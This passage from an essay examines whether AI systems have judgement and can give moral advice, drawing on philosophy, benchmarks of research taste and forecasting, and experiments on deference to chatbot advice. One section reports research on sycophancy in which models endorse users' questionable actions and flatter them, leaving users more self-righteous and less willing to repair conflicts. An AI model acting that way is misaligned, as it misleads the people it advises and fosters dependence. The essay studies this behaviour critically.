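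The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a similar distinction in *Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). Reckoning is calculation, and he expects AI to become extraordinarily good at it. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it has to suit the situation. Smith argues that nothing in AI as currently conceived comes close to it. To judge, a system would have to understand that its claims are about a real world, distinguish what is actual from what is merely possible, and care about the difference. The invented parole formula only reckons. It gives a man with 5 points a 35% risk even if a clerk has typed in another man's file, whereas a board member with judgement would want to know that the file was the right one.

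The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk replied in 2023 that this standard is highly idealised. People often fall short of it, as Smith admits, so their capacity for judgement doesn't settle who should make a decision. That depends on how often people judge well, how often the machine errs, and how much harm each kind of error does. Some formulas, for example, outperform clinicians without any commitment to the patient.

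Pamuk also objects that Smith gives no way to tell which tasks need judgement. People once took mental arithmetic as a sign of genius, then called it mindless after machines could do it, so the line between judgement and reckoning may move whenever AI improves. She suggests political decisions might need judgement while purely technical ones don't. But if almost every use of AI raises political issues, as the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh holds, that would leave very little to reckoning.

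### How models and people rated news outlets

If models only imitate judgement, their methods might show it even when their answers are right. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* by asking six models whether news outlets were reliable. They gave the models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and compared the models' answers with those of NewsGuard, an organisation whose experts rate outlets on accuracy, editorial standards and transparency.

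The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones, and the two weakest models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini, wrongly rejected 35% and 32% of them. Among reliable outlets, the models rejected right-leaning ones most often.

Loru and colleagues give reasons to think that the models relied on word associations. When the models listed the homepage words that had mattered most, politicians' names and phrases such as "deep state" came up often for unreliable outlets. The errors on right-leaning outlets fit this explanation, because a respectable conservative newspaper may share vocabulary with conspiracy sites. The models also did almost as well without the homepage. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the web address, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77.

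The keywords are weak evidence because the reasons a model lists may not match whatever produced its rating. The result with web addresses is stronger evidence, but a person asked about a famous newspaper would also rely on its reputation, which is evidence of its reliability. Relying on reputation fails when an outlet is new or has recently changed hands. The instructions also required an answer of "reliable" or "unreliable", so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would recognise that a homepage contained too little information to judge.

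For a closer comparison, 50 people and a group of AI agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the same procedure. They chose and ranked five of six criteria, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. The comparison covers 27 Italian-language outlets. The agents caught every unreliable outlet but rejected many reliable ones. The people didn't meet the expert standard either, as their verdicts had no meaningful relationship to NewsGuard's.

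The agents and the people nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, as professional fact-checkers do, while the people gave more weight to emotional language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues suggest that people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about the content, and that the model was following patterns from its training. The rankings can't support that contrast, because they were the same on this criterion. If anything, the people seem to have relied more on surface features, though they were not experts, and a trained editor might have done much better.

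### Epistemia and seven differences

Loru and colleagues warn of "epistemia", the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the researchers, has since described it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American), he calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. But in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) deny that it is a psychological quirk and attribute it to how the systems work. They add that it persists even when the answers are accurate, because the user still gets a conclusion without having weighed the evidence.

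On that second account, better test results could never show that epistemia had gone away. Epistemia would also occur outside AI, since a patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis hasn't weighed the evidence either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that the doctor has weighed it, and that a language model has no beliefs to test or revise. They list seven differences to support this.

| Difference | People | Language models, on this account |
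|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | See a situation with objects and intentions in it | Split a string into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Use statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and what might have happened | Rely on correlations in text |
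| Metacognition | Notice their own uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Lack any sense of uncertainty and must always answer |
| Value | Have something at stake in being right | Predict the next token with nothing at stake |

The claim about metacognition is too strong, because models do have information about whether their answers are right, though they often use it badly. GPT-5-mini declined most of the short factual questions in the study by Kalai and colleagues, and token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues.

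Quattrociocchi and colleagues infer from the claim about grounding that models will have trouble with sarcasm and tone, and they cite a review in which models detected irony unreliably. But *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* describes a study in which GPT-4 did at least as well as 1,907 people at understanding irony and hints, and fell short only on recognising a faux pas. It also describes a study in which six models averaged 81% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. Written tests leave out the voices and faces people normally rely on, so these results may not carry over to live conversation.

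Performance tests cannot establish whether a language model has motives or values, since a system might choose well even if no outcome mattered to it. Whether an advisor needs values of its own is a separate question.

Using a different method from people doesn't by itself show that a model lacks judgement. Meehl's formulas don't work the way a clinician does, yet they weigh evidence well. If judgement requires Smith's kind of commitment, the models' methods count against them whatever they score, but many people's methods would count against them too. If judgement means deciding what a particular case calls for, the method matters because it helps predict where the model will make errors. For example, someone who knows that a model associates political vocabulary with unreliability should distrust its verdict on an honest partisan newspaper, but can rely on it more for an obvious hoax site.

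### Choosing between research proposals

Research is a good test of judgement because scientists must choose what to try before anyone knows what will work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

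The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would match their preferences on 46 of the 92 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √(92 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.8. Fable 5 matched them on about 55, which is 1.9 standard deviations above guessing. Almost all the other models scored closer to chance, including some that lead on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

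These scores measure agreement with experts, and nobody ran the proposed research to see whether the experts were right. The researchers agreed with each other only about 53% of the time before discussion, so taste in this field is far from settled. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

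In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models judged 327 proposals that experts had separately rated for soundness. On average, they recognised 91% of the sound proposals but approved 65% of the unsound ones. More aggressive instructions raised the share of unsound proposals they rejected from 35% to 85%. This improved the overall results but also substantially changed the balance of errors, so part of the gain came from making the models harsher rather than more discerning.

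### Choosing experiments

Models do much better when they can try something and see the result. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. The model proposed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported a score, and the model decided what to try next. This continued for up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

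The main measure compares how much computing a model and the best expert attempt need to reach the same score. If the expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method in four of the problems, so that models had to work out for themselves how to measure progress. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts had not faced this harder version, so the figures may understate how well the models would compare with people under the same conditions.

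The models had weaknesses even with the scoring visible. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between repeats of an experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less protection against mistaking luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in the 540 model solutions they classified, or in any of the human ones.

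They also asked models to predict an experiment's score before seeing it. The simplest rule, repeating the previous score, had an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation made an average error below about 0.21 impossible. Recent models' average error was about halfway between these two figures. The models can evidently predict to some extent which experiments will work, though they still benefit from running them.

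### Office work and forecasts

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the work by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

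The models' faults in research tasks look like faults of judgement. They reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own work is less useful. Epoch's graders had learned what they wanted through years of doing the work, and some of that may be hard for any newcomer to guess.

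The gap between the two models is consistent with *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reports that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a single score for intelligence would hide such an odd combination.

Forecasting is the most direct test of judgement under uncertainty, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by 20 points. But four of the ten professionals beat every AI system on the individual leaderboard. The professionals also led a team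 of all 274 AI systems by 12 points.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with a company that makes AI forecasters. One of his reasons is that models have begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line once someone has written it in a formal language, so a model working on one can find out whether its steps hold.

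### Why the results differ

The tests disagree partly because they ask for different things.

| Test | What counted as right | Does the model get feedback while working? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Researchers' preferences | No | Below researchers |
| TasteVal | Measured performance | Yes, after each experiment | Best model above the best expert attempts |
| Epoch AI's tasks | Epoch's standard for its staff | Not from the graders | Below employees |
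| Metaculus | What happened | Not on that question | AI team about level with professionals |
| Mathematical proofs | Every step is valid | Yes, if a program checks the proof | Solved important open problems |

Feedback explains some of the pattern. A researcher or model that can easily test ideas can recover from a bad first choice. But the forecasters did well without feedback. Forecasting, mathematics and the experiments all pose a clear question with a definite standard of success. In Epoch's tasks, and when comparing research proposals, the model also has to work out what makes an answer good. The loss of efficiency when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method fits this explanation, though that result is uncertain.

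This weakness would also fit Smith's view that machines lack a sense of what matters. A less philosophical explanation may be that developers can more easily train models on tasks with automatic scores. If so, the weakness could shrink as developers find ways to train on tasks without them. The best score on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% within weeks, which suggests that the weakness isn't permanent.

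### What a user can infer

A model may show good judgement in one task and poor judgement in a closely related one, so success at designing experiments is little reason to trust its choice of what to study. The useful evidence is the same model's record on the same kind of question. But a headline result may be for a different system from the one the user has. For example, a result for the ten best forecasting systems on Metaculus doesn't show how well a single chatbot forecasts.

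Under the threshold rule, Fable 5's 60% score on TASTE justifies following its advice only when the loss from a wrong choice is less than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the gain from a right one. Given the score's margin of error, the true limit could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.3. A research group deciding how to spend a year should want better odds, but these may be good enough for someone choosing which of two proposals to read first.

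Users can also split a decision and give the model the part that has a definite answer. A person choosing between two job offers could ask a model with a good forecasting record how likely each employer is to cut staff within two years. No such record exists for judging how to weigh that risk against a shorter commute.

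## Moral advice and whether an advisor needs values

People also ask chatbots how to weigh the things they care about against each other, and often later events won't show whether the answer was right. Suppose Nadia has a job offer in a city four hours away. Her father, who has Parkinson's disease, and her brother both live near her. Her father depends on her most evenings, and her brother rarely helps. A chatbot can tell her how the disease usually progresses and what home care costs, but those facts don't settle how much of her own life she should give up to care for him. Philosophers disagree about whether a system with no values of its own can advise her on that, and psychologists have begun to test what people do with such advice.

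### Applying the user's own principles

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed software that takes its moral criteria from the user. They point out that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack facts or time. For example, someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin to use for a paper cup. Users enter what matters to them, and the software gathers facts, compares the options and recommends the one that best fits their criteria. Users who can't state their principles answer questions about what they would think right in various situations, and the software derives rules from their answers.

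Giubilini and Savulescu based their proposed advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal interest in the case and is always consistent. The advisor would also be impartial and consistent, but the user would say what counts as moral. All its advice would take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

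This works well for the question about the paper cup, where the principle is clear and only the facts are missing. It helps Nadia less, because she already knows that she cares about both her father and her work. If she tells the software that family always comes first, she has answered most of the question herself, but if she says only that both matter, the software has no rule to apply.

Lara and Deckers (2020) proposed an assistant that would mainly ask questions, as Socrates does in Plato's dialogues. Lara writes in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that it aims to develop users' ability to evaluate and form moral beliefs. According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, it would supply evidence, clarify concepts, check the user's logic and advise on how to carry out a decision. It might ask Nadia what she thinks she owes her father, and whether her brother owes him the same.

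The assistant would also judge whether the user's conclusions were ethically plausible, which requires a standard of plausibility. Lang (2025) doubts in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that a Socratic assistant could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions and objections it raises. Asking Nadia about her brother, for example, makes fairness between siblings part of her problem.

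### Distrusting the advisor and liking the advice

Myers and Everett (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 2025) found in four studies with 2,604 participants that people trusted artificial moral advisors less than human ones. Participants particularly distrusted advisors of either kind who gave utilitarian advice, such as to sacrifice one person to save several. Even when participants agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it in future more than with a human.

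*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings measure readers' impressions, which may partly reflect the writing. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* made a similar comparison, but gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example of style to reduce this problem.

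### Three studies of deference

A person can adopt a moral view because the reasons for it seem good, or because an advisor holds it, which is deference. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied which happens when people take advice from a language model. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and altruism. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online.

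In the first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. The advice was always selfish for some participants and always altruistic for others. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". All participants then used a slider to show what they thought should happen, from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

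Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. People rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but which of the two was named as the source made no significant difference to the advice's effect. The study was too small to show that the two were equally persuasive, since its margin of error allows for a difference of about 10 points.

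The second study tested whether an AI's past performance matters. The 490 participants first answered the laptop dilemma or one about selling a used car. They then asked their own questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants rated the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50.

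Participants then saw the original dilemma again, with advice taken from the first study but attributed to AdviceAI. Selfish advice moved their answers about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had used. Altruistic advice moved answers 6 points the other way among people who had used the useful version and 11 points among those who had used the useless one, but this difference could be due to chance. A bad record therefore did not make the AI noticeably less persuasive. The advice on the dilemma was sensible, however, and after reading it people raised their rating of the useless version from −33 to about 1. They seem to have judged the new advice separately from the AI's earlier advice.

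The third study varied the reasons given for the advice. All 663 participants used the useful version of AdviceAI and then received selfish advice on the dilemma. One group got the same reasons as before. Another got only the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length equal. A third got absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

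| Reasons for the selfish option | Average change in answers |
|---|---|
| Good | About 10 points more selfish |
| None | 7 points more selfish |
| Absurd | 7 points more altruistic |

The figure for good reasons is an estimate that assumes equal group sizes. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the recommendation as long as nothing in it looks obviously wrong. They also report that Krügel and colleagues independently found that ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others was no more persuasive with a justification than without one.

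The evidence for deference is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The difference between giving good reasons and giving none has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Good reasons could therefore have added anything from nothing to 7 points, and 7 points would double the effect of a bare recommendation. The restated dilemma also reminded people of the $300 offer, which is the main reason to choose the selfish option. Some participants may have reconsidered that reason for themselves instead of deferring.

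The effect of absurd reasons is clearer, because people moved in the opposite direction from the advice. Landes and colleagues treat this reversal cautiously because they had not predicted it, but it does show that people read the reasons closely enough to notice nonsense.

### Advice that tells users they are right

A model that gives plausible reasons for whatever the user already wants would pass this kind of inspection. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a form of sycophancy in which models endorse users' actions and flatter their view of themselves. They tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on more than 11,000 questions and statements.

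On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do far more often than people did. People did so 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, which apparently means percentage points, or a rate of about 87%. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had condemned the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a question from someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

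The 51% figure doesn't measure sycophancy alone. The community had voted against every author in the sample, so even an impartial judge's disagreements with the community would count as siding with the author. The gap was also large on the general advice questions, which don't have this problem.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then compared sycophantic replies, which endorsed the user's behaviour, with replies that criticised it. In two experiments, participants imagined that they were in a conflict from the forum. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

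| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human (801) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also trusted the sycophantic replies more, rated them as better and were more willing to come back for advice. Neither a friendly tone nor labelling the advisor as human made a significant difference to how people judged the conflict, although people trusted the advisor more when it was labelled as human. The experiment had about four times as many participants as the first study by Landes and colleagues, so it is better evidence that a label doesn't protect people.

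The experiments had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. So we can't tell how much of each difference arose because flattery made people more self-righteous and how much because criticism made them less so. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If Nadia writes that she is exhausted and feels guilty for wanting to leave, a sycophantic reply would be that she deserves a life of her own. That may be true, but the reply might never mention what her father wants.

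### Whether an advisor has to care

One explanation of such failures is that a language model doesn't care about the truth or the user. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater call ChatGPT's output "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. Citing them and the philosopher Shannon Vallor, Landes and colleagues add that a model's advice does not come from a concern for truth, authenticity or any other value. Smith's account of judgement requires a similar concern. On this view, nobody vouches for the chatbot's reply to Nadia, even though it may look like advice.

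Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models can't make genuine assertions. When people tell each other things in the ordinary way, the speaker takes the listener's aim into account and tries to get things right for them, an attitude Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a cooperative exchange, we owe this respect to anyone who shows it to us. Since we don't owe it to language models, he concludes that they lack the respect that genuine assertion requires. He allows that we might still learn from a model as we learn the time from a reliable clock.

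Someone who thinks a model can take a user's aims into account will probably reject the step about what we owe in return. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to give something proper weight in deciding how to act, and to act accordingly. If a future model had that disposition, we could conclude that we owed it something, rather than that it lacked the disposition because we owe it nothing.

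Other philosophers disagree about whether a model could ever respond to moral norms. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that systems built to optimise can't, because responding to a norm requires treating some boundaries as absolute, such as not trading a patient's welfare for efficiency, and stopping when they apply. *Artificial Persons* (2026) finds no conceptual barrier to an AI forming judgements and limiting its actions in light of moral norms. It credits leading models with considerable competence already, though it doesn't claim that any current system fully does this.

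Even if current models care about nothing, they may still be able to give advice in the ordinary sense. A careers adviser who finds her clients tedious still advises them. Caring about someone also doesn't guarantee good advice. Nadia's aunt may love her and still urge her to stay, because the aunt would have to help if she left.

Nadia has a reason to trust a friend who cares about her, because she can expect that friend to notice what she left out and to tell her unwelcome things. If an advisor doesn't care, she needs some other assurance, such as a good record or, for professionals, a legal duty of loyalty. The comparison with a clock fails here because people can check a clock against other clocks, but Nadia has no such check for how much a daughter should sacrifice. A chatbot's lack of care is therefore a good reason for her not to take its word for what she ought to do, but a weaker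 reason to ignore an argument or a fact that she can assess herself.

### Thinking from the advisee's standpoint

Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, argues that advising is a way of thinking together about a problem that belongs to one of the people. Both pretend, in a way, that they share the problem, but the problem and the reasons that bear on it stay the same, and the person who asked remains responsible for solving it. He rejects the view that advising means an ignorant person defers to a wise one, because people often get useful advice from friends who know no more than they do. The demand that an advisor deserve trust makes most sense if advising is that kind of deference.

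Habgood-Coote draws on David Gauthier, who in 1963 called advice "a device to bring one person's judgement to bear on the problems of another". He added that someone who tries to make the decision and impose it is no longer advising. In one of Habgood-Coote's examples, Tariq asks Hannah how to train for a marathon. She makes him a plan, then starts phoning early to wake him and delivering meals to his house. Her help may be useful, but she has gone beyond advising and made his project partly hers.

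On this account, advice should start from the beliefs and preferences of the person who asks. For a chatbot advising Nadia, those include what she thinks she owes her father and what the job means to her. It could try to change her mind, for example by pointing out that she calls the job unimportant but has mentioned it in every message. It shouldn't replace her question with a general one about the duties of adult children.

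Whether a chatbot can think with someone in this way depends on what thinking together requires. The advisor needs no stake in the outcome, since Hannah could have given Tariq a plan and left it at that. But if both sides must intend to think together, a model without intentions can only supply material for Nadia's own thinking, as a book can. If only the right conduct is required, a chatbot might qualify, because unlike a book it can ask about her situation, work from her answers and leave the decision to her.

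Current chatbots don't reliably behave this way. In the British medical experiment, users often left out symptoms, and the chatbot never learned about them. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it tells Nadia to take the job without asking who would look after her father. Sycophantic models fail differently, by accepting the user's first account of a conflict without question.

Moral problems also involve other people. If only Nadia's values count, her father's interests matter only as much as she already thinks they do. Habgood-Coote lets the advisor argue for a change of view, which would help a selfish advisee. But to do that, the advisor needs some idea of when a view should change, and can't get it entirely from the advisee.

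### Which of the user's values to follow

The advisee's values may also change, and an advisor that follows them must then choose between the old and the new. Suppose Nadia told a personalised advisor two years ago that she never wanted to be someone who left her family, and now she says she wants independence. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The advisor could "drop anchor" and hold her to her original values, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever she values today. An anchored advisor would be of little use to someone who has rightly changed her mind, but one that chases the horizon would approve any lapse as soon as she stopped regretting it.

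Lang proposes that the advisor reason with the user about the change. It would keep one model of Nadia as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and revise both as it learned more. When the two models conflicted, it would ask whether she had reconsidered her values or was giving up because caring for her father had become so hard. It would also resist sudden changes of direction unless an important event justified them.

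Lang adds that some decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices. In these, each option is valuable, neither is better overall, and the person has to settle the matter by committing to one. Nadia's choice may be like this. If so, an advisor could remind her of past commitments and describe what each option would involve day to day, but it couldn't find the correct answer for her.

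Reasoning with the user doesn't remove the designer's influence. Someone has to decide how much evidence the advisor needs before it accepts that the user's values have really changed, and a high standard would favour the older values. A personalised advisor would also know a great deal about what influences its user. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang responds to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, whom he reads as arguing that personalisation and joint reasoning can't by themselves stop bad actors from manipulating people.

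### Values that developers train in

Developers also build values into general-purpose chatbots, and say so. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and character the company wants the model to have, including honesty and care for the people it talks to. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, including avoiding flattery and not steering users towards an agenda. These documents state what the companies intend, but training can produce something else. For example, Cheng and colleagues argue that training models for immediate user satisfaction has probably made them more sycophantic.

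Training and instructions that aren't about ethics can still affect moral advice. Fellows of FASPE, a programme in professional ethics, note that choices about training and system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) carry assumptions about how people should behave. A model's reply to Nadia will reflect a view about what to mention first, whether to suggest a carer, and whether a daughter needs a reason to leave or a reason to stay. Even a list of pros and cons reflects such a view, because somebody or something has to choose what goes on it.

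The clearest case for value-free advice is a conditional recommendation like those of Giubilini and Savulescu, or a probability that users combine with their own costs under the C/(B + C) rule. Either can leave much of the evaluation to the user. But Nadia would first have to put an evening with her father and a promotion on a single scale, which is what she doesn't know how to do.

In this sense, every advisor has values, but it can have them without caring about anything. A parole formula, for example, has the values reflected in its designers' choices. Values acquired in training are likewise enough to make a model's advice biased or considerate, whether or not the model has any concern of its own. People can therefore test which values a model's advice reflects without first settling whether the model has a mind.

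Developers have to decide whose values an AI advisor should use. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early system that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist scored each option on four duties, and the system searched for a rule that reproduced all her verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice approximated one person's opinion. Modern chatbots learn from far more people, but they still have to give a user a definite answer when those people disagree.

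Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, argues that more training data won't solve this. In many factual subjects, truths fit together, so a model can use some of them to work out others. Given that Lyon is south of Paris and Marseille is south of Lyon, it can infer that Marseille is south of Paris. According to Queloz, moral truths don't fit together in this way, because values are plural, can conflict and have no common measure. A model might learn that keeping a promise mattered more than money in one case, and that kindness mattered more than a promise in another, but it can't work out from these cases whether Nadia's career should outweigh her evenings with her father.

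Queloz concluded that people have to do more of their practical thinking themselves. Muriel Leuenberger replied that the personal nature of such thinking is a reason to prefer general advisors to personalised ones. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*, Queloz took up her argument but held that general advisors face fundamental limits too.

A human friend couldn't derive the answer from other cases either, so Queloz's argument applies to human advisors as well as machines. It counts against any advisor that presents its answer to Nadia as the result of applying general principles correctly, but less against one that helps her see what she would gain and lose.

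Tests of models' moral competence so far provide little evidence about this kind of help. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared scenarios. These scenarios supply the morally relevant facts, but Nadia's first message might not mention her brother.

### Weighing the reasons and ignoring the source

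If users judge the reasons for themselves, it may not matter whether a model cares about them or whose values it reflects. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) defends this approach by distinguishing authority from inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she relies on him. If he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. People can even learn in this way from a remark the speaker doesn't mean. In another example, Rahij tells Sonja, as a running joke, that she has botched the statistics in her new paper. She thinks back over her draft and realises that she did make a mistake.

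A chatbot could help Nadia in the same way by suggesting that she is staying mainly to avoid her brother's disapproval. The model neither understands nor cares about her family, but she may recognise at once that the suggestion is true. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai think moral advisors should work like this because people who merely follow instructions get no practice in moral thinking. They cite Vallor's warning about moral deskilling, the gradual loss of moral abilities that people stop using. They favour Socratic advisors because these ask questions rather than give recommendations that people could simply follow.

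The experiments by Landes and colleagues suggest that people don't reliably weigh the reasons given for advice. If participants had been doing so, advice with good reasons should have persuaded them more than advice with none, and the study found no clear sign of that. Participants largely said that the AI had not affected their answers, so they may not notice when they defer to it. But these were small dilemmas about other people's laptops and cars, and someone deciding about her own father has more reason to think hard.

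Weighing reasons carefully has limits too. Many moral reasons depend on facts, and Nadia has to rely on the chatbot or her father's doctor to know that his illness will probably progress slowly. She also sees only the reasons the model selected. In the first study, GPT-4o wrote persuasive arguments for keeping the promise to the uncle and equally fluent ones for breaking it, and people tended to move towards the side they read. Someone who judges each argument fairly can still reach a one-sided conclusion if all the arguments come from the same side.

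So the source still matters, because it determines which reasons reach the user. Nadia could reduce this problem by asking for the strongest cases for going and for staying before she says which she prefers. She would still have to notice what both cases leave out, and she might learn more about that from talking to her father than from another prompt.

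## Proposals for a duty of loyalty in AI advice

Nadia can't see why a chatbot gave her some reasons and left out others. Clients of financial advisors have the same problem, because they hear only about the funds the advisor chose to mention. So the law makes many of these advisors answerable for how they choose. In 2026, several researchers proposed making companies similarly answerable for AI advice. On this view, a chatbot's advice could be legitimate even if the chatbot cares about nothing, as long as someone is accountable for it.

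### What a financial advisor owes a client

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in another person's interest. The law imposes it where one party depends on another's expertise and could easily be exploited, as patients depend on doctors. Suppose Nadia asks a human advisor to invest money for her father's care. Under the duty of loyalty, the advisor must not favour a fund because it pays a commission. Under the duty of care, the advisor must act competently, which includes comparing fees and noticing that Nadia will need the money within a few years. Under the duty of confidentiality, the advisor must not sell news of her father's illness to an insurer.

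An advisor who picks a sensible fund that then loses money hasn't breached any of these duties. An advisor can also breach a duty of loyalty without causing the client a loss. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of a lawyer who trades stocks on information from a client.

### Evidence about the assistant and its developer

People often rely on institutions whose staff they know nothing about. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophers who call this kind of reliance "confidence" and distinguish it from trust. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's motives may still have confidence in the hospital because of professional norms, certificates and laws. More evidence of this kind reduces the need for trust.

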